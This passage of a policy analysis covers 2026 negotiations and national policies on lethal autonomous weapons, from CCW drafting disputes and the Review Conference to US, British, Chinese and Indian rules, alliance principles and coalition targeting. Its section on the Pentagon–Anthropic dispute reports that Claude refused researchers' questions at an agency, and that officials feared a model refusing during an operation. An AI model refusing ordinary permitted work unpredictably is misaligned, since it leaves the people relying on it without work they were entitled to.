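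Denmark's formulation is probably the easiest to defend. Denmark said that humanitarian law contains no explicit rule on human judgement and control, but that nobody can use an autonomous weapon lawfully without some human involvement. How much is needed, it said, depends heavily on context. Both camps could accept this, though a drone crew couldn't use it to decide what to do.

Belgium didn't want paragraphs that merely restated the law, and thought their value lay in explaining how to apply the law to these weapons. Ukraine, which fights with such drones every day, said that leaving terms undefined can be a deliberate strategy, but warned that states should choose it "with our eyes open". It supported keeping some criteria, such as a judgement based on anticipated effects, which it compared to the reasonable military commander test that the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia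 applied.

Wording that adds nothing to the law can pass by consensus, but it gives armed forces little guidance. Some governments will refuse more useful wording because it adds to the law. The chair's four paragraphs tried to avoid this problem by presenting practical measures as an explanation of existing duties, which is why the status of those measures mattered so much.

### Required measures or a set of tools

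The ICRC said all the measures are required for autonomous weapons, "even if their specific details will vary in each case". It pointed out that the draft set no maximum area or duration. Two of the measures required only that users be able to limit the weapon's effects and to deactivate it. The ICRC said the list was already a minimum baseline and would become meaningless if states treated it as optional.

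Canada disagreed because it thought the measures should depend on the context. It did not regard them as existing obligations, or as cumulative ones, which a state must fulfil all together. Israel called them practical tools and wanted the list to begin with words such as "can include, where appropriate". Australia said it could not support wording that required the measures in all circumstances. Pakistan replied that the measures were not a menu from which states could choose for convenience, and Bangladesh feared that permissive wording would make essential safeguards optional.

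The weapons themselves support Canada's side less than one might expect. A commander chose the waters for the anti-submarine weapon with a two-day timer, and the weapon has a narrow target profile, settings that it can't change, and a way of shutting down. The ship's gun has a crew, a sector of fire and an off switch. Both can meet all four measures, which are so general that it is hard to find an ordinary weapon for which one of them makes no sense.

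Particular details are disputed. The December draft listed the number of engagements among the things to limit, but the chair later deleted that item. Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC wanted it back, while Denmark welcomed the deletion. Norway explained that the weapon would need some kind of reauthorisation after a set number of attacks. That requirement suits a drone hunting vehicles better than an air defence battery in the middle of a raid. The ICRC could answer that the battery's cap could be very high, but a cap nobody expects it to reach would do little to limit its use.

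The United States did not fit neatly into any of these camps. It considered three measures always necessary under the rules on attacks: a responsible human chain of command, an assessment of the anticipated effects, and steps to limit harm to civilians. It said feasibility affects how thorough an assessment can be, but not whether one is required. It also asked for more than the ICRC did by objecting that "can" was too weak, since an attacker doesn't comply with the law merely by being able to limit the effects.

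The United States wanted a weaker requirement on deactivation. Its delegate objected to the phrase "in a timely manner" because humanitarian law sets no abstract time limits. The delegate preferred a rule borrowed from the CCW's landmine protocol, under which users would neutralise a weapon, where feasible, once it no longer served its military purpose. A minefield outside an enemy port may serve a military purpose for as long as the war lasts, so it could stay armed for years.

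China wanted to keep the limit on types of targets but had concerns about listing scale, duration and area, because different battles call for different measures. It also considered the word "responsible" in "responsible chain of command" subjective. According to the machine transcript, it said that legal obligations are internal affairs and that there can be no uniform standard for them.

Israel objected to the measure on changing mission parameters, arguing that software may lawfully update itself within limits that people set in advance, without anyone approving each change. Belgium thought the measure too loose, because the "human" who authorised a change might work for the manufacturer. Belgium wanted approval to come from a person operating the system, who would know something about the attack.

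The chair eventually introduced the list with wording that made it neither mandatory nor optional. Norway called this "quite clever", and Pakistan could accept it as long as nobody made the list expressly optional. It may have been the only wording everyone could accept. But if an army's drone lacks a timer, the army can cite this wording to argue that the measure didn't apply, and its critics can cite it to argue that it did.

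### Why "control" moved in front of "human"

During the session the chair changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". In the old order, "human" naturally covers both nouns. Israel said this wording strongly suggested continuous human control over the weapon's operation. In the new order, "human" applies only to judgement, so control can include anything that keeps a weapon within its limits.

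Britain supported the change for a similar reason. It argued that human mechanisms are only some of the controls an armed force uses, and that others govern the equipment. One example is a timer that disables a mine after two days without anyone watching.

Pakistan answered that people always take such measures. They draw the boundary, set the duration, choose the target profile and keep the means to deactivate the weapon. If the text attached "human" only to judgement, readers might conclude that a machine could control itself. This worry was plausible, since Finland told the room later that afternoon that an autonomous weapon's "onboard intelligence and self-control" could abort an attack at any point. Human Rights Watch (2026) also urged delegations to link "human" to both "judgement" and "control".

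Delegations also disagreed about whether judgement or control comes first. According to Pakistan's and Japan's reports of its statement, the African Group held that judgement comes before control and informs it, since a commander has to decide what the law requires before she can make a weapon comply with it. China thought that judgement is part of control, but was willing to return to the old order.

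Most states that disliked the change offered to accept it on conditions. Belgium pointed out that "human judgement and control" was already a compromise for governments that had wanted "meaningful human control". It would accept the reversal if the rest of the paragraph became stronger and the list of measures stayed mandatory. Bulgaria would accept it if the next sentence, in which human beings exercise control directly or indirectly, stayed in the text. Greece also preferred the old wording, but thought this sentence made the meaning clear enough.

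Greece was probably right. If the text states that people exercise the control, the order of the nouns changes little in law. It may still matter in politics, because officials will quote the short phrase without the sentence that explains it. By then the phrase had also lost the adjective "context-appropriate", and a separate paragraph on relevant factors served the same purpose. Sri Lanka objected to that paragraph as well, because armed forces could cite the operational context whenever they wanted a lower threshold.

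### The cuts of the last two days

On 3 September 2026 the chair circulated a revised draft without the paragraph on making, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. According to that day's United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it is treaty language, but that replacing it with "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Because the text needed consensus, he removed the paragraph and left the subject to future negotiations.

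Austria and Brazil regretted the loss but still supported the draft. Switzerland called the draft a minimum basis and warned that further deletions could endanger the whole package. South Korea's delegate said the group had already reached its goal and should stop proposing changes that weren't critical.

More changes followed anyway. On Friday the chair stopped the clock, a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past its deadline while officially remaining on the last day. Delegates returned at 7:30 p.m. and finished in the early hours of Saturday.

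Human Rights Watch says the final text had by then lost its references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for the removals. Austria told a meeting the following week that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, but it didn't name the delegations.

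France listed further gaps, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. On Friday, Türkiye was still explaining how it read the measure on mission parameters, so negotiators seem to have dropped or reduced it that night. Panama regretted that the text lacked some operational guidance on applying human judgement and control.

These losses matter for control over effects. The ICRC had treated predictability and reliability as part of what makes the ban on weapons with uncontrollable effects workable. According to the chair's summary, the adopted text instead requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. That requirement is useful but weaker, because a commander can understand a weapon that is unreliable, such as a drone that she knows mistakes one tractor in ten for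 a rocket launcher.

The removal of design and development also weakens the American idea of feasible intervention, because if engineers have no duty to consider intervention, a commander may receive a weapon with which it was never feasible. Other parts of the text may partly make up for this, since the chair said it contains measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life.

Accounts of the text's legal scope differ. Human Rights Watch says negotiators narrowed it from all international law to humanitarian law alone. The chair said the requirement of control and human judgement serves compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is close to the American compromise and could include human rights law where that applies. UNODA lists the adopted report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, but the public summaries don't quote its clauses in full, so they can't settle points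 that depend on exact wording.

### What the consensus covers

The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) carried the Dutch foreign minister's announcement that 128 countries had agreed. Going by the summaries, their agreement extends about this far:

| Subject | What the parties accepted | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | A working description of LAWS | Later changes to it, and programs that only recommend targets |
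| Human role | Control and human judgement are needed for lawful use | How much, by whom and at what moment |
| Form of control | People may exercise it directly or indirectly | Whether they must be able to act after launch |
| Measures | A list of relevant measures | Whether every weapon needs all of them |
| Responsibility | Measures on responsibility and accountability | How to apply them in practice |
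| Legal force | Elements that could go into an instrument | Whether the instrument will be binding |

The description of LAWS is broader than some delegations wanted. Before adoption, the chair recorded that it depends on what a system can do, and that the group had not adopted proposals to base it on the system's purpose or primary function. A drone that can find and attack its own targets would therefore seem to fall under the description even if its crew usually steers it by hand. A state can't exempt a weapon from the rules by calling its autonomous mode a backup. The description also covers many weapons that people normally control closely, which is a reason for the measures to vary with how a weapon is used.

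It is still unclear how firm the agreement on the description is. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?"

Russia and Austria both let the text pass, but they can interpret it differently. A week after the adoption, Russia, which holds that each state should decide the forms of control, told the parties that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. Austria gave its warning about divergent national approaches at the same meeting. Russia can read "directly or indirectly" as permission to choose, while Austria can read "needed" as a requirement that someone will have to define.

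The outcome Austria warns of could arise if one army decided that a loitering drone needs a live link, its neighbour decided that a map and a two-hour timer are enough, and both cited the same paragraph. A villager's protection would then depend on whose drone was overhead. Russia's supporters can reply that humanitarian law has always worked this way, since armies also differ over which precautions are feasible. But courts, military manuals and decades of argument have narrowed the meaning of "feasible", and they have not yet done the same for "indirect control".

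As a modest start, India wanted the group to become a place where states discuss how they apply the agreed elements at home, and the United States proposed voluntary exchanges about national practice. Such exchanges could reveal that two armies require very different minimum levels of human control for similar drones, but they wouldn't oblige either army to change. States would also probably say least about the weapons that worry others most.

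### The General Assembly vote and the Review Conference

By September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations on binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were CCW parties, about 55 per cent of the membership. The CCW decides by consensus, so a majority was not enough to open negotiations.

The United Nations General Assembly does vote by majority. In October 2026 its disarmament committee, the First Committee, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that the ICRC describes it as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. That is about 84 per cent of the UN's 193 members, and more than twice the 76 states that had spoken up for binding rules in Geneva. Part of the gap may come from the Assembly's larger membership, and part from the word "instrument",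 which doesn't have to mean a treaty. A General Assembly resolution of this kind is also easier to support because it creates no legal duties.

The CCW's Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

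The conference instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that the parties settled on the word "develop" because some delegations had refused "negotiate". According to the same report, most countries supported a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one.

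The new mandate to "develop" an instrument goes further than the group's previous one, which was to formulate elements of an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the new mandate a significant achievement and said the path to a binding treaty was still open. She acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

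Both reactions are reasonable, because the experts now have a purpose, a deadline and a text to start from, but the conference created no new restriction on any weapon. The group also has to recommend a legal form by consensus, the same rule that kept the conference from choosing one. If Russia or the United States still opposes a binding protocol in 2028, the 70 parties that want to negotiate one can't outvote that country there.

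Those states could take the September text to another forum and negotiate a treaty among themselves. Russia has called discussion elsewhere counterproductive, and South Africa, which wants negotiations, has also warned against moving them outside the CCW. Their concern is partly justified, because the main military powers could stay out of such a treaty. But if treaty supporters rule out every other forum, the states that oppose binding rules have little reason to give way in Geneva.

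## National policies, alliances and coalition operations

While the Geneva group works through its new mandate, a drone crew's duties come mostly from its own government and from the law of war as that government interprets it. The United States has published the most detailed rules. Most other states have published little beyond their diplomats' statements at CCW meetings.

### The American directive

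American policy on autonomous weapons dates from 2012. The current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), is an order to the American armed forces. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. A separate rule requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon to use appropriate care and follow the law of war.

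This judgement requires a person to assess the surroundings and decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It doesn't require manual control or a human in the loop, so the weapon can then operate by itself. A commander who studies a valley, confines a drone to it for an hour and launches it could therefore meet the standard without seeing a target.

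Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, objected that neither version of the directive makes clear what level of judgement is appropriate. That's true, but other parts of the directive are more definite. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get further input from an operator. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Operators must be able to see the weapon's status and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. These rules apply to every weapon the directive covers, so the United States already imposes a kind of shared minimum on itself, even though its diplomats in Geneva resisted a general duty of timely deactivation.

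Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials. Before formal development starts, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before the forces field it, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve it. A later version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differ substantially from what the officials approved.

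A drone that searches for tanks would need this review. The Phalanx gun on a crewed ship wouldn't, as long as an operator supervises it and it fires only at objects, to stop attacks that are too fast or too numerous. Drones that attack only what an operator has picked don't need it either. The directive doesn't cover mines or cyber weapons, even though sea mines and worms like Stuxnet are among the hardest weapons to control after release. It also doesn't cover systems that aren't weapons, which presumably includes a headquarters program like Maven. The law of war still applies to all of them.

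Another exemption covers supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels. It is harder to justify, because the main reason for letting a ship's gun fire without approval is to protect the crew.

Harvard's clinic also points out that high-level officials can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". Commanders will most want new weapons quickly during a war, so the waiver could remove the safeguard when mistakes would do the most harm.

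### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth loosened the rules for buying small drones but left the directive in place. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (March 2026) noted that, contrary to some news reports, American policy doesn't prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon's plans for military AI are ahead of its rules. In April 2026 it revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change, according to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes a current practice in which a human initiates actions, and a new chapter anticipates systems in which AI initiates them while humans monitor. The chapter states that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply any. A Pentagon official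 replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The doctrine and the reply could both be accurate, since the doctrine is about the future and the official was talking about the present. But the Phalanx has selected its own targets for decades, so the official's statement is accurate only if Phalanx software doesn't count as AI or its engagements don't count as critical.

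In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in September, but no update seems to have become public by late November, so the 2023 text is probably still the policy. Annual reviews would let the rules keep up with the technology, though allies may find it hard to plan around a standard that could change every year.

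The directive binds American forces, but the department can rewrite it without Congress's approval. In June, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed tried to change that with the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would put requirements for reviewing autonomous weapons into statute. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported in July that the Senate's draft defence act contained such rules. The less detailed House version would require the Pentagon to update its directive. Neither version was assured of passing the full Congress.

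### Britain, China and India

Britain's 2022 policy paper on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That may mean real-time supervision, or control through limits that people set on how the system operates. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence issued internal rules for putting its AI principles into practice. British and American policy are close in substance because under both, a commander's decisions before launch can provide enough human control.

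China takes a different approach and describes the weapons it would ban. In 2018, according to the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank that reviewed national positions in August 2024, China characterised LAWS as fully autonomous weapons that nobody can terminate after deployment. In a 2022 working paper it divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has five features:

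- it is lethal
- it operates without human control for its entire task
- nobody can terminate it once it has started
- it kills indiscriminately, whatever the conditions or targets
- it learns by itself and can expand its abilities beyond what people expect

An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous but must stay under human control, comply with humanitarian law, and allow people to suspend it at any time.

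If a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable, the ban would cover hardly anything an army would want to buy. Jamming is pushing armies towards a kind of weapon that fits neither of China's two categories, such as a drone that keeps hunting for tanks after losing its radio link. The drone is lethal, and nobody controls it or can stop it, but it isn't unacceptable because it attacks only what fits its target profile and its software doesn't learn. It isn't acceptable either, because people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time.

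China's criteria are also a proposal to other states. China hasn't published a comparable order for its own forces, so outsiders can't tell whether Chinese commanders have to follow either list.

India chaired the Geneva expert group in 2017 and still prefers that forum to any other, according to Carnegie. It considers a binding treaty premature and was one of four states that voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023. Indian diplomats stress that humans remain responsible for the use of weapons. In October 2024 the armed forces adopted a framework for evaluating whether military AI is trustworthy, using criteria such as reliability, security and transparency. India has published no rule on how much control a commander needs over a weapon that picks its own targets.

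| State | Phrase or test | Systems covered | Binding force | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but not mines or cyber weapons | Order to the forces, which the department can change | Senior officials for many new weapons, commanders for each use |
| Britain | Context-appropriate human involvement | Weapons that identify, select and attack targets | Government policy with internal rules | Ministry of Defence and commanders |
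| China | Five features of an unacceptable weapon | Autonomous weapons | Proposal to other states | Not public |
| India | Human responsibility, with no fixed test | Autonomous weapons, and military AI in general | Diplomatic position and an internal framework | Government and armed forces |

No outside body can overrule any of these governments on what its phrase for human control requires. Domestic courts in some countries might review a decision, but they would rarely see a weapon's settings.

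### A supplier sets its own limit

The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested whether a company could set a stricter standard than its customer. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) describes how Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on fully autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans, while Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be allowed any use it considered lawful. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but the company didn't claim that such weapons are always wrong.

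On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), and Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. In March he issued two designations, each under a different law. Anthropic challenged them in separate courts, which reached opposite results.

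In August a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the first designation didn't meet the terms of its statute and was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. That designation was made under a different statute, which covers manipulation by "any person", while the statute in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority in Washington therefore didn't require hostile intent, but the dissenting judge thought the second statute required malice too.

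The government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Pentagon feared deaths if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and that the court found this fear reasonable. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also held that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements.

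The Pentagon has since stopped using Anthropic's products, a spokesperson confirmed in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, but the California ruling still blocks the broader restrictions. Anthropic has asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged them to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it.

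The June memorandum has made the Pentagon's position general policy. It requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology, according to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The rule would deter other suppliers even if Anthropic eventually won in court.

The Pentagon has a serious argument that voters can remove a government that makes bad decisions about force, but not a company's management, and that an officer in combat needs to know the software will work. The argument is stronger against a model that refuses unexpectedly than against a limit both sides wrote into a contract, because planners can plan for a limit they know about. Anthropic's defenders can say that a seller may decline to sell for a use it considers unsafe, and that Anthropic's engineers know the model's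 weaknesses better than the customer does.

Whichever side one takes, though, the episode suggests that suppliers' limits are an unreliable way to set standards. When the Pentagon changed suppliers, the limit ended with the contract. OpenAI's restriction, as Varella described it, applies where law or policy requires human control, so the Pentagon can loosen it by changing its policy. A supplier's limit might matter more if many armies bought the same software on the same terms. This is plausible, since NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025, but governments would probably insist on contracts without such limits.

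### Principles without inspectors

Several groups of states have adopted principles on military AI that stop short of a treaty.

NATO adopted six principles of responsible use in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They cover all military AI, including programs that recommend targets. On human control, they mainly call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. The governability principle adds suitable human-machine interaction and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The wording closely follows the Pentagon's AI principles of 2020, which the American directive incorporates. The thirty allied governments thus agreed on a shared vocabulary, but it is no clearer than the Pentagon's vague original.

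The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. States that endorse it agree that military AI should operate within a responsible human chain of command. They also agree that they should have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train users to avoid automation bias, and build in safeguards such as a way to deactivate a system. The declaration doesn't require a person to approve or supervise an attack.

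In the same year, the Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits on responsible AI in the military domain. Each summit has ended with a text that governments could endorse.

| Text | Endorsing states | What it asks of humans | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO principles, 2021 | All allies, 30 then and 32 now | Appropriate judgement and care, clear responsibility | States outside NATO |
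| Political Declaration, 2023 | Nearly 60 by the end of 2024 | Responsible chain of command, trained users | China, Russia, India |
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 | Humans remain responsible and accountable | Russia, India, Israel |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | 61 | Appropriate human involvement, including judgement and control over force | China, Russia, India |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | Human responsibility, clear chains of command | United States, China |

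China endorsed the 2023 text but declined the 2024 one, and the United States endorsed both but declined the 2026 one. Neither government said it had abandoned the principle of human responsibility. Friction between Washington and its European allies may explain part of the fall in endorsements in 2026, and some governments may have tired of signing declarations. Whatever the reasons, the states whose support matters most can withdraw it without penalty.

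Nobody checks compliance with any of these texts. NATO set up a review board in 2022 to develop a certification standard for AI, but the board can't inspect a member's weapons. States that endorsed the American declaration met in March 2024 to compare how they were carrying it out, and the REAIM texts encourage similar exchanges. These meetings can help an army that lacks a test for automation bias copy one from an ally, but they can't show whether a drone crew follows the test in wartime.

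### What people in nine countries think

The governments disagree more than their citizens seem to. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) analyses an online survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated on a seven-point scale how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. Three were non-lethal: finding supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three were identifying possible targets for air strikes, suggesting options for attack during combat, and operating a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

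The last of these had the least support in every country, including China, the United States and Germany, whose governments take quite different positions in Geneva. Support was lower for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones and fell as the AI took over more of the decision.

People who saw AI as beneficial to society and people with hawkish views on foreign policy were much more supportive of military AI. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for the fully autonomous system. This follows almost directly from how the questions were worded, since someone who calls such weapons unacceptable will naturally rate one as inappropriate. More surprisingly, people who thought AI was risky for society were also more likely to support military AI. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them see military AI as a strategic necessity.

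The survey is good evidence of a shared ranking but weaker evidence for any particular rule. It gave only one example for each combination of lethality and automation, so some of the difference in responses may come from the task itself. Hardly anyone objects to finding a safe evacuation route, for instance. The autonomous example could describe either a gun that protects a base or a robot that hunts soldiers, so a respondent who disliked it might still accept a defensive system such as the Phalanx. The example also assumes that whatever the system destroys is the enemy.

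Ipsos collected the answers in January 2026, the month before American missiles hit the school in Minab. Respondents were then more comfortable with software that identifies targets for air strikes than with a fully autonomous system. They might answer differently now, even though nobody has shown that AI chose the school. The sample also leaves out Russia, India, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine, so it can't show that people in the states most involved in these weapons agree.

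### When allies with different rules fight together

Allies have long dealt with differences by letting each government refuse particular tasks. Officers call this holding a "red card". During NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, for example, governments could keep their own aircraft away from targets they objected to. A red card works when a coalition asks one country's pilots to bomb a particular bridge, but it works less well when countries share data, because the supplier may not know which weapon will use the data, or in which mode.

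Their legal duties differ as well. Most NATO members are parties to Additional Protocol I, but the United States and Türkiye are not. The United States accepts many of the same rules as customary law, and its directive requires legal reviews of new weapons, much as the protocol does. But it isn't bound by the protocol's wording, including the requirement that attackers treat a person as a civilian if in doubt. Two allies could therefore set the same recognition software to different thresholds, each following its own lawyers' advice.

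Suppose one ally, North, flies a surveillance aircraft, and another, South, operates loitering drones. North's policy requires a person to approve each target. South's policy lets a commander set an area and a type of vehicle, and the drone may then search and attack without further approval.

North's radar picks up a vehicle leaving a wood, and an analyst labels it "probable rocket launcher" on a shared network. South's software matches the label to the drone's permitted targets and sends the drone to find the vehicle. At 60 km/h, the vehicle could be anywhere within 4 km after four minutes, a circle of about 50 square kilometres. After ten minutes, the circle covers about 314 square kilometres. At the invented rate used earlier for farmland, 0.05 lookalikes per square kilometre per hour, a drone searching for half an hour would meet about one civilian lookalike in the smaller circle and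 about eight in the larger one. A six-minute delay in the message therefore makes the same attack much more dangerous for civilians, even though both countries have followed their own rules.

The label causes a further problem because North's analyst wrote "probable" on the assumption that somebody would look at the vehicle before firing, as somebody in North's forces always does. South's drone has no such step. South's commander may in turn assume that North's analyst has already verified the target. If the drone then hits a grain lorry, the analyst and the commander can each say, perhaps sincerely, that checking was the other's job.

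South's commander decided to use the weapon, so she should answer for the strike. She knew that the drone wouldn't check the label, and she could have asked how old the data were. North may share some legal responsibility if it knew that its help would contribute to an unlawful attack. But no treaty bans South's drone as such, and North can't have known about a lorry that nobody had seen. North's failure is that it has no rule about its data, only one about its own weapons.

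A few simple measures would help. North could attach the time of the observation and its confidence to each label, and mark some data as unsuitable for automatic attack. South's software could discard labels more than a few minutes old. South would also have to tell North which modes its drones use, which may be the hardest part because armies keep such settings secret even from allies.

Sharing data can also give people more control. If an ally's aircraft tracked the fast missile from the earlier air defence example at 50 km, the ship's crew would have about 30 seconds to decide instead of three, less any network delay. The crew would lose that extra time if a rule stopped North from feeding data to any weapon with an automatic mode.

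Allies made mistakes of this kind before they had autonomous drones. In June 2015 Dutch aircraft struck an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosives inside blew up much of the neighbourhood and killed at least 70 civilians. An independent Dutch commission found in January 2025 that the Netherlands had relied too heavily on American information. Dutch officers had a "red card", the right to refuse the mission, but that right is of limited use when an officer's only information about the target comes from an ally.

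### The cluster munitions precedent

States have already had to work out how a country that bans a weapon can fight beside one that uses it. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions forbids its parties to use these weapons or assist anyone else in doing so. Most NATO members joined, but the United States did not. On its own, the ban on assistance might have made it risky for a British or German officer to serve in an American-led headquarters.

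Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions lets parties take part in military operations with non-party states that might do things the convention forbids. The parties still may not use cluster munitions themselves, or expressly request their use when the choice of munitions is within their exclusive control. They must also tell those states about their own obligations under the convention and make their best efforts to discourage those states from using the weapons.

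A treaty on autonomous weapons could copy this. North could keep flying its surveillance aircraft for the coalition, but it couldn't ask South for an autonomous strike when North alone controlled the choice of weapon. It would also have to press South to keep a person involved. Without such a clause, states that depend on American forces would probably refuse to join a strict treaty that the United States stayed out of.

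Human Rights Watch argued that Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions permits general participation in joint operations but doesn't excuse deliberate help with a forbidden act. Canada's law is looser and allows Canadian officers in some joint operations to direct activities that may involve an ally's use of cluster munitions. If states still disagree this much about a treaty adopted in 2008, they would disagree at least as much about sharing target data. That can be the most direct form of help, because a radar track may determine what a drone hits, whereas refueling a bomber assists whatever the bomber does.

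Cluster munitions are also easier to recognise than autonomous weapons. They scatter smaller bombs, and an ally on the ground can usually tell afterwards that they were used. The same drone can attack under an operator's direction on one mission and choose its own targets on the next, and the wreckage may look identical. A clause on autonomous weapons would therefore have to cover the choice of operating mode instead of the choice of munition, and North could rely on it only if South kept records and was willing to show them.

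## A shared minimum with specific rules for each kind of system

A clause that lets allies with different rules fight together works only if states have agreed on what the treaty forbids. Several proposals would cover every weapon but treat a sea mine differently from a missile defence gun. The ICRC would ban a few kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest. Other proposals would set a separate rule for each field of warfare, or grade every system on a single scale.

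### Banning weapons that target people

The ICRC (2026) proposes a "two-tier" approach. It would ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people directly, and allow all others under strict limits. The Geneva draft of July 2026 had no ban on targeting people. The ICRC called for such a ban again after the review conference in November, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

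The clause the ICRC proposed in August covers weapons triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", which is close to the wording of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. In effect, the ICRC is asking states to extend that ban from mines triggered by pressure plates to weapons triggered by cameras.

Its main reason is that a person's legal status can change within seconds. A soldier becomes a protected person once he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. Governments also disagree about which signs mean surrender. The ICRC notes that France and Belgium treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it only as a wish to negotiate. A programmer would have to pick one meaning, and the soldier holding the flag wouldn't know which one the system used.

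Using such weapons in large numbers could also break the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that nobody will survive. If a swarm whose software can't recognise the wounded attacks a platoon, the drones might strike again at anyone who still moves, even though no officer ordered them to leave no survivors. The ICRC also expects such weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

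Existing treaties treat weapons aimed at people more strictly than weapons aimed at equipment. The mine ban covers anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines, and the ban on blinding lasers leaves armies free to use lasers against equipment. The ICRC says that bans work best when they are adopted before armies have the weapon, as with blinding lasers.

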